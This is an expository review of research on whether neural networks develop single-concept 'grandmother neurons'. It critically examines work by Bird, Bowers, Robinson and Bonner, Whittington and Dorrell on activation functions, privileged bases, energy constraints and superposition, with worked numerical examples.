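The first study, *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, turns a cone from one of the directions that a hidden layer's activation function favours (its privileged basis) to another. If the activation vectors cluster around these directions, more of them fall inside the cone each time it passes one. In the study's analogy, the vectors are dust in a dark room, and the cone is a spotlight that lights up more dust when it passes a corner where dust has settled.

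Let p and q be two privileged directions at right angles, each of length 1. When the cone has turned through an angle θ, its centre points along

c(θ) = p cos θ + q sin θ

and the method counts the share of activation vectors v inside it:

S(θ) = (number of vectors with v · c(θ) / |v| ≥ ε) / (number of all vectors)

The threshold ε sets the width of the cone. The cone includes every vector within 26° of its centre at ε = 0.9, and within 41° at ε = 0.75. Bird repeats the full rotation for every pair of privileged directions and plots all the curves together.

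In a layer of two units, the vector (3, 1) is inside the narrower cone when the cone points along the first axis, but outside it when the cone points along the diagonal. The vector (2, 2) is inside only when the cone points near the diagonal. Vectors gathered on the axes therefore produce peaks at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and vectors gathered on the diagonals produce peaks halfway between those angles. Evenly spread vectors produce a flat line. Because the formula ignores each vector's length, it detects vectors that point in similar directions, whether or not they are close together.

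A signed version of the score subtracts the share of vectors in the opposite cone, centred on −c(θ). It suits tanh, whose negative outputs also carry information. If 40% of ship pictures lie in the cone and 10% lie in the opposite one, the signed score for ships is 0.3. A score of zero can mean either that the two cones hold equal shares of the vectors or that both are empty.

### Alignment follows the activation function

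Bird applied the method to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer called the latent layer. An autoencoder has no output unit for each class, so its task doesn't directly reward a hidden unit for representing a class. Bird also modified tanh so that it could act along any chosen set of directions instead of the units' axes. With twice as many directions as units, the function amounts to ordinary tanh along rotated axes, since the positive and negative ends of each axis count as separate directions.

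The main result comes from a network for handwritten digits (MNIST) with 24 latent units and 48 privileged directions, tested on new images with ε = 0.9. No activation function came before the latent layer, so tanh could not have aligned the vectors simply by squeezing them. Before training, hardly any vectors fell inside the cone. After training, the curves rose and fell in step with the privileged directions, and in some planes the cone held about 90% of the digit images at its peak. A randomly directed vector in 24 dimensions has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of falling inside a cone of that width. In many other planes the count stayed near zero, so the vectors had gathered around only some of the 48 directions.

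In a control with 10 units and 20 privileged directions, Bird turned the cone through three sets of directions: random ones, the units' own axes and the privileged ones. Only the privileged directions gave a regular signal. The units' axes produced one small peak that did not recur. In an ordinary network the units' axes are the privileged directions, so the two are easy to confuse. The control separates them and shows that the vectors line up with the directions privileged by the activation function, and that the units' axes have no separate effect.

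However, this kind of alignment is very different from selectivity. A direction close to 90% of the digit images must be close to images of at least nine of the ten digits, so a unit on that axis would be useless for detecting any one digit. Something nearly all the images share, such as their dark background, may cause the alignment.

Vectors do not always gather on the directions that the activation function favours. When Bird gave a small network's activation function 25 evenly spread favoured directions in a layer of 24 units, the vectors gathered in the gaps between them. In larger networks of this type, the vectors aligned with the favoured directions instead. When there were many more directions than units, the vectors aligned with the directions in some networks and gathered between them in others. The activation function evidently influences where the vectors go, but it can push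 them away from a favoured direction as well as towards one.

### Three claimed grandmother neurons

To look for concepts, Bird computed the signed score separately for each of the ten classes of photograph in CIFAR-10. The table lists the classes in order of peak score for three privileged directions in a larger autoencoder, with ε = 0.75.

| Suggested meaning | Positive end, strongest first | Negative end, strongest first |
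|---|---|---|
| Woodland, as against sky and water | frogs, horses, trucks, deer, dogs, cats, birds, cars | ships, aeroplanes, slightly cars |
| Vehicles, metal or grey, as against homes with pets | trucks, cars, aeroplanes, ships, less so horses and birds | dogs, cats, slightly frogs and deer |
| Eyes | dogs, frogs, cats, deer, cars, birds, horses, slightly ships | aeroplanes, trucks |

Bird considers all three likely grandmother neurons. They are rotated directions, not the network's original units, but this matters little because the modified tanh treats them as ordinary tanh treats units. It matters more that each direction grades nearly all ten classes. The supposed vehicle detector also leans towards horses and birds, and cars appear at both ends of the woodland direction. On this evidence, none of the three meets the exclusivity condition for its suggested concept.

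The other conditions are mostly untested. CIFAR-10 has no labels for sky, water or eyes, so one can't tell from the class scores how many pictures of eyes a direction picks out. Bird didn't switch off any of the three directions, so there is no evidence that the network relies on them. The planes were also "hand-picked", and some privileged directions showed no variation between classes. Without knowing how many directions Bird searched, one can't compare the three with what a search would find by chance.

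Bird inferred the suggested meanings from the class orders, and the paper describes this interpretation as subjective. Bird proposes that cars score like animals on the eye direction because the network responds to headlights as if they were eyes. But trucks also have headlights, and they fall at the opposite end. The sky and vehicle directions are more convincing, though simple properties of the background, such as how blue or bright it is, might produce similar orders.

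The order of the classes along a direction can fit more than one label, as an example from the digits shows. One direction responds most to 1, 7, 3 and 2, then, after a gap, to 5, 9, 4, 8, 0 and 6. Bird tentatively labels it as a hook shape, open to the left, near the top of the digit. "No closed loop" fits the order at least as well, since every digit without a loop comes before every digit with one, if 4 counts as having a loop. Choosing between the labels would require new images that vary the hook and the loop separately.

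The sky and vehicle directions are therefore plausible grandmother neurons in the weak sense, but the eye direction is doubtful even in that sense. Bird calls the results preliminary and recommends a test on images with labelled objects and parts. But the abstract of *The Spotlight Resonance Method* on the conference website contains the phrase "clear examples of so-called grandmother neurons", while the abstract in the paper omits "clear".

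### Tanh with and without axes

The first study varied which directions the activation function favoured, but always favoured some. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that favours none. For a vector x of weighted sums,

ordinary tanh: f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …, tanh xₙ)

isotropic tanh: f(x) = tanh(|x|) × x / |x|

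Ordinary tanh acts on each unit separately, while isotropic tanh shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction. The two agree on the units' axes, where both turn (2, 0) into about (0.96, 0). They differ elsewhere. For example, ordinary tanh turns (2, 1) into (0.96, 0.76), which changes its angle from the first axis from 27° to 38°, while isotropic tanh gives (0.87, 0.44), still at 27°. Rotating a vector before or after applying isotropic tanh gives the same result, so the function gives the units' axes no special status.

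The networks were again autoencoders. Bird trained them on CIFAR-10 with an optimiser and starting weights that treat all directions alike. In the simplest networks, the activation function came only after the latent layer, so any difference between the networks' latent layers must have arisen during training, through the corrections passed back from the later part of the network.

Those corrections depend on the slope of the activation function. Suppose a vector of length 2 receives a small push at right angles to it. If the vector lies on a unit's axis, ordinary tanh passes back the whole push. If it lies on the diagonal between two axes, ordinary tanh passes back only 21%. Isotropic tanh passes back 48% in both places. Training with ordinary tanh therefore moves vectors at different rates depending on where they lie relative to the axes. This makes an uneven distribution likely, but according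 to Bird, whether the vectors collect on the axes or between them depends on the particular function.

Bird noticed in the same analysis that training corrects long vectors more heavily than short ones, a mismatch that *The Affine Divergence* (2025) examines further. This mismatch affects both kinds of tanh, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Projecting the vectors onto planes

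For this study Bird replaced the cone with the Privileged-Plane Projective method, which preserves the vectors' lengths. The method takes two units at a time and uses the plane spanned by their axes. It keeps an activation vector only if more than 75% of its length lies in that plane, and plots the vector's two coordinates there. It then overlays the plots for all pairs of units. With 18 units there are 153 pairs.

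In a layer of three units, the vector (4, 3, 1) has a length of 5.10. Its projection onto the plane of the first two units has a length of 5, or 98% of the total, so the method plots a point at (4, 3). The projection onto the plane of the first and third units keeps 81% of the length, so the method also plots a point at (4, 1). The projection onto the plane of the second and third units keeps only 62%, so the method leaves it out. One vector can therefore contribute several points. A vector close to a single axis contributes a point to each of the 17 planes, out of 153, that include that axis.

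Bird trained five networks with each kind of tanh for up to 125 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and plotted their 18 latent units at several stages. With ordinary tanh, the points gathered during training into narrow beams, mostly along the axes but sometimes along diagonals or at other angles. One of the five networks had only diagonal beams. With isotropic tanh, the points formed a broad, roughly circular cloud. Bird calls the first pattern quantised, but the vectors become discrete only in direction and still vary in length.

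Late in training, about 200,000 points typically met the threshold in networks with ordinary tanh, compared with about 2,000 in those with isotropic tanh. Bird takes this to mean that the great majority of activation vectors had joined the beams. That doesn't follow, because each vector can be counted up to 17 times. If every vector were counted 17 times, 200,000 points would represent fewer than 12,000 of the 50,000 training pictures.

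The comparison with isotropic tanh also needs a baseline. A vector in a random direction in 18 dimensions has about a 0.13% chance of meeting the threshold for any one plane, so 50,000 such vectors and 153 planes would give roughly 10,000 points. Ordinary tanh produced about 20 times this baseline, which is still a large effect. Isotropic tanh produced only a fifth of the baseline, so its vectors probably weren't spread evenly over all directions either. They may have bunched around a common direction far from every plane, as one might expect with photographs whose brightness values are never negative.

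Repeated counting can also create faint patterns. When Bird applied the method to random vectors with no preferred direction, some plots showed slight concentrations on the axes. Data distributed evenly between 0 and 1 produced stronger false patterns along the diagonals, which largely disappeared when Bird rescaled each input value to a standard average and spread. The beams were much sharper than these artefacts, appeared with and without rescaling, and grew during training only with ordinary tanh. The difference between the two functions therefore looks real, but this conclusion rests on visual judgement of the plots, because Bird gives no statistical measure of how discrete or aligned the vectors are.

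Among networks with 18, 24 and 32 units, those with wider layers had denser beams on the axes. But with 12 units, some networks with ordinary tanh had even fewer points near the axes than those with isotropic tanh. Bird suggests that their vectors pointed away from the axes, perhaps because a narrow layer can represent more with combinations of units.

### The Leaky-ReLU networks

Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, which could itself encourage certain patterns, so Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU. This function leaves a positive sum unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 0.01. The isotropic version divides the length of vectors shorter than 1 by 100, subtracts 0.99 from the length of longer ones, and leaves every vector's direction unchanged.

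Ordinary Leaky-ReLU again produced beams, while the isotropic version produced a smoother cloud. But when Bird used rescaled pictures, the beams in the first latent layer usually lay at the two ends of a single diagonal, and only rarely on an axis. In some later layers, more beams lay along the axes.

Bird attributes the diagonal to the region where every unit's sum is positive, the only one in which Leaky-ReLU changes nothing. In an 18-unit layer, that region takes up only 1 in 2¹⁸ directions (about 1 in 262,000). In Bird's explanation, training moves vectors to the region's border. The plots can't confirm the details, because a vector with equal outputs from all 18 units has only a third of its length in any one plane and so never appears. A visible diagonal beam must come from vectors dominated by two or three units.

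Two further variants of Leaky-ReLU treated positive and negative values alike, as tanh does. Their beams lay along the axes more often than those of ordinary Leaky-ReLU. This supports Bird's view that a function's symmetry (the rotations and reflections it respects) helps to predict where the vectors gather. It is also too coarse to say that functions acting on each unit separately favour the units' axes, because ordinary Leaky-ReLU acts this way, as tanh does, yet often produced clusters that no single unit could identify.

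### Reconstruction error

Preventing discrete directions usually improved the networks' performance in these experiments, which suggests that they didn't need such directions to do their task. With rescaled CIFAR-10 pictures, isotropic tanh had a lower error on test images than ordinary tanh at every width and depth Bird tested. The isotropic version of Leaky-ReLU also had the lowest error in every comparison. Most of the exceptions came from unscaled pictures. For example, ordinary tanh did best in a network with 32 units and two further hidden layers. On the digits, ordinary tanh had a slight advantage in one of the rescaled designs.

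Bird calls these results preliminary and suggests that quantisation loses information that an autoencoder needs. The experiment doesn't distinguish that explanation from other effects of the activation functions. Ordinary Leaky-ReLU shrinks every negative value almost to zero, which is harmful in a layer that has to describe a photograph with 18 numbers. The isotropic version shortens a vector of length 10 to 9.01 and keeps its direction. It might therefore reconstruct pictures better even if the vectors were equally clustered in both networks.

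Isotropic and ordinary tanh differ in range as well as symmetry. Isotropic tanh limits the length of the whole vector to 1, whereas ordinary tanh lets each of the 18 outputs approach 1, so the vector's length can approach 4.24. The results do show that small autoencoders can work without the beams. A classifier might benefit from them, because it has to discard differences within a class.

### From beams to grandmother neurons

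Bird writes in the abstract that discretisation "could constitute a prerequisite" for grandmother neurons, and in the conclusion that the response to anisotropic functions "appears to explain the downstream emergence of grandmother neurons". The first claim is about what grandmother neurons need and the second is about what produces them, so each needs its own evidence.

For the stronger claim, the beams would have to lie on the units' axes. The study's own results include several arrangements in which they don't:

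| Activation function | Where the vectors gathered | Consequence for single units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tanh | Mostly in beams on the axes, sometimes diagonal or at other angles | One unit dominates on an aligned beam |
| Ordinary Leaky-ReLU, first latent layer | Usually in two beams on one diagonal | Several units respond together |
| Isotropic tanh, shallow networks | In a broad cloud | No special unit |
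| Isotropic tanh, some deeper networks | In dense patches off the axes | A cluster is spread over several units |

The patches in the last row appeared in the first latent layer of deeper networks, whose later layers had smoother distributions. Bird expects such clusters when they suit the data, and stresses that isotropic functions don't prevent them. These clusters in real networks correspond to the rotated clusters that carry information without a selective unit.

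Even a beam on an axis meets only part of the definition of a grandmother neuron. All its pictures activate one unit strongly and the others relatively weakly, but they may not show the same kind of object. They could be frogs, trucks and ships that share a bright lower edge. Connecting the beam to a concept requires knowing which pictures lie on it, and the second study did not sort the vectors by class or any other label.

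Bird fills this gap with the sky, vehicle and eye directions from the first study, and considers the two studies together to confirm a prediction about meaning. But the first study found those meanings in different networks, with a different measure, in planes chosen by hand. Bird acknowledges that an end-to-end analysis remains to be done. This would involve training matched networks with ordinary and isotropic tanh, measuring how well each unit separates labelled concepts, comparing the units with random directions in the same layer, and then switching off the best units. If Bird is right, the units should do clearly better than random directions with ordinary tanh, and no better with isotropic tanh.

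Clusters aren't a general prerequisite for selective units, because units tuned to parts of an evenly filled circle can be selective without them. Discrete beams may still be a common route to concept units in practice. The studies support the narrower conclusion that, in small autoencoders, an activation function applied to each unit separately can draw activation vectors into beams and often align them with the units' axes. Because the function contributes to both the clustering and the alignment, these results give no reason to attribute any resulting selectivity to clustering alone.

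### Networks whose units are interchangeable with directions

Bird's next use of isotropic functions makes the role of the axes especially clear. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, exploits the fact that a rotation R can pass straight through such a function:

W₂ f(W₁x) = W₂Rᵀ f(RW₁x)

The two sides describe networks with different hidden units and identical outputs. Bird used this equivalence to rotate hidden layers so that each unit received input from only one unit in the previous layer, which makes it easier to see which units can be removed. The networks were 20 sets of classifiers with hidden layers of 100 units, trained on photographs of 256 kinds of object. Rotating a layer this way changed their outputs by less than 0.001% on average, which Bird attributes to rounding errors.

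If the class clusters in such a network lay at right angles to one another, a rotation could align each cluster with its own unit's axis, or spread each across all the units, without changing the network's outputs. The number of grandmother neurons would therefore depend only on which description of the network the researcher chose. Bird tested whether the networks could grow and shrink without losing their function, and did not look for concept units.

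### Specialised units without an activation function at the output

Evidence from larger networks suggests that something other than the activation function can also make the units' axes special. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) examined image networks, including vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The transformer layers they studied have no activation function at their output.

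They used each layer's outputs to predict brain scans of one person looking at photographs of natural scenes. They then kept only the units with the largest weights in that prediction and fitted it again. If a few units predict the scans nearly as well as the whole layer, the useful information is concentrated in those units. To find out whether this depended on the axes, Robinson and Bonner repeated the analysis after rotating the layer at random, and again after rotating it to its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. Their score for specialisation is

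(original axes − random axes) / (principal components − random axes)

where each term stands for how well the selected dimensions predict the scans. Suppose that a small set of dimensions reaches a correlation of 0.25 on the original axes, 0.20 on random axes and 0.30 on the principal components. The score is then 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The rotations lose no information, so a positive score reflects only how it is distributed among the units.

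Some transformers scored about as high as their principal components, despite having no activation function at the output. Among networks with the same architecture, those trained to match pictures with text, or trained without labels, had more specialised units than those trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

Robinson and Bonner's result contradicts Bird less than it first appears to. The latent layer in Bird's simplest autoencoders also had no activation function, and it took on the preferences of the one that followed. Transformers have activation functions inside their blocks, which could affect other layers in a similar way. The result therefore shows that a layer can develop specialised units without an activation function at its own output, but activation functions elsewhere in the network may still contribute.

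Networks with the same architecture differed in specialisation depending on how they were trained. This counts against treating the activation function as a sufficient predictor, since something in the training must matter too. Robinson and Bonner suggest optimisers that adjust each weight separately as a leading possibility. Bird avoided such optimisers to isolate the activation function, so neither of the 2025 studies could have detected their effect.

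The specialised units may not each respond to a single concept. A unit can help to predict a brain scan because it responds to large objects, open landscapes or bright colours, and the analysis did not test which. Some transformers also have a few units with extremely large outputs, and if much of a layer's variation comes from those units, the layer's original axes will resemble its principal components. The study shows that the units' axes can matter for reasons beyond a layer's own activation function, but not whether those reasons also make a unit respond to one concept and little else.

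## Other conditions that tie a concept to one unit

Robinson and Bonner's result suggests that something besides a layer's own activation function can make single units special. The causes researchers have proposed are the need to hold several things in memory at once, noise, penalties on activity, the optimiser and the form of the labels. Having to represent many concepts has the opposite effect, because it encourages concepts to share units. Some of these conditions act on clusters, and others would have the same effect without them.

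### Several words in memory at once

A distributed code causes no trouble as long as a layer represents one thing at a time. Suppose four units represent four words by these patterns:

A = 1100

B = 0011

C = 1010

D = 0101

Each word has its own pattern, so a later layer can always identify a single word. But if the layer has to hold two words and their patterns add up, A and B give 1111, and so do C and D, so the later layer can't tell which pair produced the sum. Von der Malsburg described this ambiguity, the *superposition catastrophe*, in 1986. With one unit per word, A and B give 1100 and C and D give 0011, which removes the ambiguity.

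In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues at Bristol trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once, and found units selective for single letters and single words. The more words the network had to superpose, the more such units it learned. Bowers's *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (2017) shows one of the network's 200 hidden units responding selectively to "cot". When the network stored only one word at a time, each unit responded to many words, according to the university's press release, carried by Neuroscience News as *Why Do Some Neurons Respond Selectively to Words, Objects and Faces?* Bowers and his colleagues proposed that the need to hold several things at once explains why some neurons in the cortex are so selective.

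Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, separated the effect of holding several words from the effect of vocabulary size. Their network received lists of up to nine "words" and had to repeat them in order. Each word combined one of ten first letters, one of ten vowels (some of them pairs such as "ea") and one of ten last letters, giving 1,000 possible words. They trained the network on 30 or 300 of these, singly or in lists. They then presented all 1,000 words one at a time and scored each of the 200 hidden units for each letter. The score was the unit's lowest output for words with the letter minus its highest output for words without it, so a positive score meant that the two sets of outputs didn't overlap.

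| Training | Vocabulary | Units with a score above 0.1 | Recall of untrained words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | None | 81% |
| One word at a time | 300 | None | 100% |
| Lists | 30 | None | Very poor |
| Lists | 300 | 33, for 23 of the 30 letters | Almost as good as for trained words |

The network in the third row limits the argument, because it held several familiar words at once without selective units. It apparently learned to guess which familiar words were most likely to have produced the blend, which fails for new words. Selective units appeared only with 300 words, when too many combinations fit each blend. The catastrophe therefore favours selective units when the network can no longer rely on guessing.

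List training with the large vocabulary also took 15 million trials, so the selective units might have come from long or difficult training. To test this, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by reducing the number of hidden units. With only ten hidden units, training took 10 million trials and still produced no unit with a score above 0.5. They also correctly predicted which earlier models of this type would contain selective units. Two models that could recall new syllables had 18 and 12 selective units, while one that failed on new letters had none.

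The ablation results were much less clear-cut than the scores. Removing a unit that switched on for one letter made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words with that letter and almost none of the others. But removing one unit for "i" with a score of 0.99 caused no errors, while removing another that scored only 0.42 made the network get every word with an "i" wrong. The only selective unit for "x" was also dispensable.

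Clustering can't prevent the superposition catastrophe, since the patterns A to D could each be the centre of a perfectly tight cluster. Avoiding it doesn't strictly require selective units either. Those four patterns are ambiguous when combined because A + B = C + D. In the four rotated clusters from the argument about orientation, A and B add up to (1, 0, 1, 0), while C and D add up to (1, 0, −1, 0). A later layer can recover both words from either sum, although no single unit identifies a word. Holding several things at once therefore requires patterns that can still be told apart after they are added, and something else has to align those patterns with the units' axes. The Bristol networks used a sigmoid activation function, which squeezes each unit's sum into the range from 0 to 1 and so treats the axes as special.

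In the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary, many units had two bands of activity, one near 0 and one near 1. The other three networks had no such bands. Banding and selectivity therefore arose together from the same training, which gives no reason to think that either caused the other.

Brains may also have other ways to avoid the problem. Bowers and colleagues mention models that store a list in connection strengths, or that could alternate rapidly between patterns. These models can keep distributed codes because only one item is active at a time.

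### Shared features and noise

Networks that never hold two things at once can still learn selective units. Bowers describes a network that Vankov and Bowers trained to map several photographs of each person to one output pattern. Sixteen of its 500 hidden units each responded selectively to one person's face. A network that mapped random patterns to other random patterns learned no such units. The difference might come from having many inputs for each output, or from the photographs themselves.

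*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) used artificial data. Each input was a list of 500 zeros and ones from one of ten classes. All members of a class shared a block of 50 ones, and the other 450 digits were random. A hidden unit counted as local if it completely separated one class from the rest by a margin of more than 0.05, whether it switched on or off for that class. Every network classified all its inputs correctly, but usually no more than 10% of the hidden units were local.

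Networks learned far more local units when only a ninth of the random digits were ones than when two-ninths or a third were. At a ninth, any two inputs from the same class were closer together than any two from different classes, while at the higher shares these distances overlapped. Tight, well-separated clusters in the input therefore went with more selective hidden units. When the researchers randomly switched off digits in the shared blocks, the number of local units fell, reaching about zero when they switched off 40%.

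This is good evidence that the structure of the classes matters, but the data with tighter groups also made each class easier for a single unit to detect. A unit that adds up one class's block gets 50 for every member of that class. For other inputs, it gets about 6 on average if a ninth of the random digits are ones, and about 17 if a third are. Gale and colleagues call the shared block a "short-cut", and it may matter more than the clusters it creates.

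Heavy dropout also increased the number of local units. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. The networks averaged 18 local units without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout, 21 with 50%, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. Gale and colleagues suggest that local units protect against this noise. With 20% dropout, a fully distributed pattern always loses about a fifth of its information, while a single local unit survives intact four times out of five. If three units represent the same class, dropout removes all of them only 0.8% of the time. But 20% dropout did not increase the number of local units, so any such benefit showed up only at higher dropout rates.

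Dropout could act this way with or without clusters, although the experiment tested it only on clustered classes. It also treats the units' axes differently from diagonal directions, because deleting a unit removes its whole axis but only part of a diagonal direction.

### The cost of activity

A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and every spike uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that these two constraints can tie each unit to one factor, an independent property of the input such as an object's size or brightness. Their basic proof is for a linear layer with fixed total variance, so the layer can't save energy by setting all its activity to zero.

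Take two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two units could represent them in either of these ways:

aligned: z₁ = e₁ + 1 and z₂ = e₂ + 1

mixed: z₁ = 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4 and z₂ = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4

The constants are the smallest ones that keep every output at zero or above. In the mixed code, for example, the first unit's weighted sum falls to −1.4 when e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1, so it needs a constant of 1.4. Apart from the constants, the mixed code is a rotation of the aligned one, so the distances between activation vectors are the same in both. But the total mean squared activity is 2.67 for the aligned code and 4.59 for the mixed one, so a penalty on activity favors the aligned code even though the distances don't distinguish the two.

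No clusters are involved. The activation vectors fill a square evenly, and the cheapest code still gives each factor its own unit.

A unit that follows one factor isn't necessarily a grandmother neuron, however. A unit for size, for example, responds to every object to some degree. The theory comes closer to grandmother neurons when the factor is the presence or absence of something rare. Suppose a grandmother appears in 1% of pictures. A unit that gives 1 for her and 0 for everything else has a mean squared activity of 0.01. A unit with the opposite responses carries the same information but has a mean squared activity of 0.99, so an energy penalty favours the first unit. The penalty doesn't limit a factor to one unit, because four units with half the activity each have the same total squared activity as one unit with full activity.

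Whittington and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of six independent factors. The hidden units separated the factors only when the researchers combined non-negative outputs with penalties on both activity and weights. When the inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors, only the later layers separated them. The general theorem needed a correction after publication and now assumes, among other things, that activity depends linearly on the factors, so the evidence from these deeper networks is experimental.

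Real properties are seldom independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show that properties can each get their own unit without being independent, provided that their extreme values occur in enough combinations. Suppose one unit adds two uncorrelated properties ("sources"), each with a lowest value of −1. If both can be at −1 together, the unit needs a constant of 2 to keep its activity from going negative, which adds 2² = 4 to its mean squared activity. Two separate units each need a constant of 1, which adds only 1² + 1² = 2, so separating the properties gives a lower mean squared activity.

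If the two low values never coincide and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit's constant adds only 1.44, and mixing gives the lower total. The two totals are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41. The full theorem applies a similar comparison to every possible weighting of the sources and accounts for correlations. If every combination of extreme values occurs, one source per unit gives the lowest total, even if some combinations are much more common than others.

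Because only the extremes matter in this idealised network, a single input can decide the outcome. In one simulation, removing one data point from a corner of the range turned a code with one source per unit into a mixed one. Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in a nonlinear network trained on images with one bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied there. With energy penalties and non-negative outputs, the hidden units separated region from position. Leaving out corner combinations of region and position mixed the two, but leaving out those along the diagonal did not.

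The same held for an autoencoder trained on images of scenes, whose latent units could take only certain discrete values. Because this constraint applies to each unit separately, it makes the units' axes special as well as making their values discrete, so the result can't show that discreteness alone would be enough.

The range condition may also explain a discrepancy between two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Butler and colleagues found that the cells kept a purely spatial code when rewards were more likely in some places but possible anywhere. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards those sites. Dorrell and colleagues trained a model network that kept space and reward in separate units when at least some of its rooms had randomly placed rewards,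 but its units responded to both when every room had fixed sites. The model accounts for results that were already known, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

Assuming perfect reconstruction is a weakness, because it gives a one-in-a-million input as much influence as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very improbable inputs. A single rare input, such as a photograph of a grandmother on the moon, is therefore unlikely to reorganise a real network.

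The same work suggests that selective units may appear polysemantic when an experimenter's list of concepts is incomplete. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see the third object's units respond to both known ones, and would wrongly call those units mixed.

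*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the energy argument to explain specialised cell types, and adds that differences in the constraints on individual neurons encourage "clustering of similarly tuned units". Such a grouping of cells doesn't imply that the activation vectors form groups.

### The optimiser and the labels

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient and treats all directions alike. The optimiser Adam adjusts the size of the step for each weight separately:

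step for weight i = −η × mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

Here mᵢ is a running average of that weight's gradient, vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and with the usual correction for this, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about η on the first step, regardless of the gradient's size.

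This makes the result depend on the axes. Leaving out the minus sign, a gradient of (3, 1) gives a first step of (η, η), which lies on the diagonal. Rotating the axes by 45° beforehand changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83), but the step is still (η, η). Rotating that step back gives (1.41η, 0), which lies on an axis. Gradient descent would give the same step, (3η, η), in both cases.

Every weight into a hidden layer belongs to a particular unit, so Adam distinguishes the units' axes from other directions whatever the activation function is and whether or not the inputs form clusters. Adam doesn't pull everything onto the axes, though, since its first step in the example's original coordinates was diagonal. The formula makes alignment possible, but how often training produces it would have to be measured by experiment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* lists optimisers, starting weights, normalisation,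 regularisation and the output layer as possible sources of a privileged basis, and describes their relative importance as unclear.

Class labels may also tie a concept to one unit. Classifiers usually learn from one-hot labels, in which the label for the third of ten classes is a list with 1 in third place and 0 elsewhere. The output layer then has one unit for each class. Bird suggests that using one-hot labels may privilege a basis and contribute to neural collapse. But neural collapse can occur in any orientation, so the labels alone don't determine the clusters' orientation.

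Gale and colleagues found that one-hot labels led to fewer local units in the hidden layer, although they had expected more. Their standard networks had to produce, for each class, a pattern over 50 output units with 25 of them on. When they replaced these patterns with one-hot labels, very few local hidden units appeared. They suggest that a network needs only a few local units, and that the output layer already supplied them. They infer that local units are unlikely in the last hidden layer of deep classifiers.

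Whittington and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that if a network explicitly reads out a category, the hidden layer should have at least one unit for it. Both positions can be right, because the energy theory requires non-negative outputs and a penalty on activity, and the networks in the labelling experiment had no such penalty. Adding it to the same networks would show whether it restores the local units. Either way, one-hot labels can make the hidden layer form clusters without making its units selective.

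### More concepts than units

A layer that gives every concept its own unit can represent only as many concepts as it has units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, describe the alternative, called superposition, in which one unit helps to represent several features, so the layer can represent more features than it has units. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the inner workings of networks, describes two assumptions behind the idea of such features. The first is that a network's activity breaks down into parts that a person can understand separately, and the second is that each part has its own direction in activation space.

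Three concepts can share two units if their directions are 120° apart:

cat: (1, 0)

tram: (−0.5, 0.87)

violin: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer has one ReLU unit per concept, whose weights are that concept's direction. For a cat alone, the three weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct output of 1, 0 and 0. If a cat and a tram appear together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the next layer gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it detects both at half strength. If all three concepts appear, their vectors cancel and the layer detects none of them.

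The alternative is to give cats and trams a unit each and ignore violins. Suppose each concept is present in a share p of the inputs, independently of the others. The mean squared errors are then

dedicated units: p

shared units: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

Sharing units gives a lower error than dedicating them if p, the fraction of inputs in which each concept appears, is below about 46%. Rare concepts can share units because they rarely occur together. If each concept appears in 1% of inputs, the error is 0.01 with dedicated units and about 0.00015 with shared ones. If each appears in 60% of inputs, the error is 0.60 with dedicated units and 0.86 with shared ones.

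This calculation also helps to explain the Bristol experiments, where selective units appeared in networks trained to recall lists of letters. To recall a list, a network must represent many letters together, however rare each one is in the language as a whole. Sharing units between letters does more harm when the letters often occur together.

Clustering does not change the incentive for concepts to share units. Pictures of a single cat, tram or violin could form three perfectly tight clusters in this layer, at the corners of the equilateral triangle seen in neural collapse. The second unit would still respond to both trams and violins, with opposite signs.

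Bird makes a related point about capacity. A layer of n units has 2n aligned directions, the positive and negative ends of each axis. It has 2ⁿ diagonal ones, in which every unit is equally active and either positive or negative:

| Units | Aligned directions | Diagonal directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 48 | 16,777,216 |

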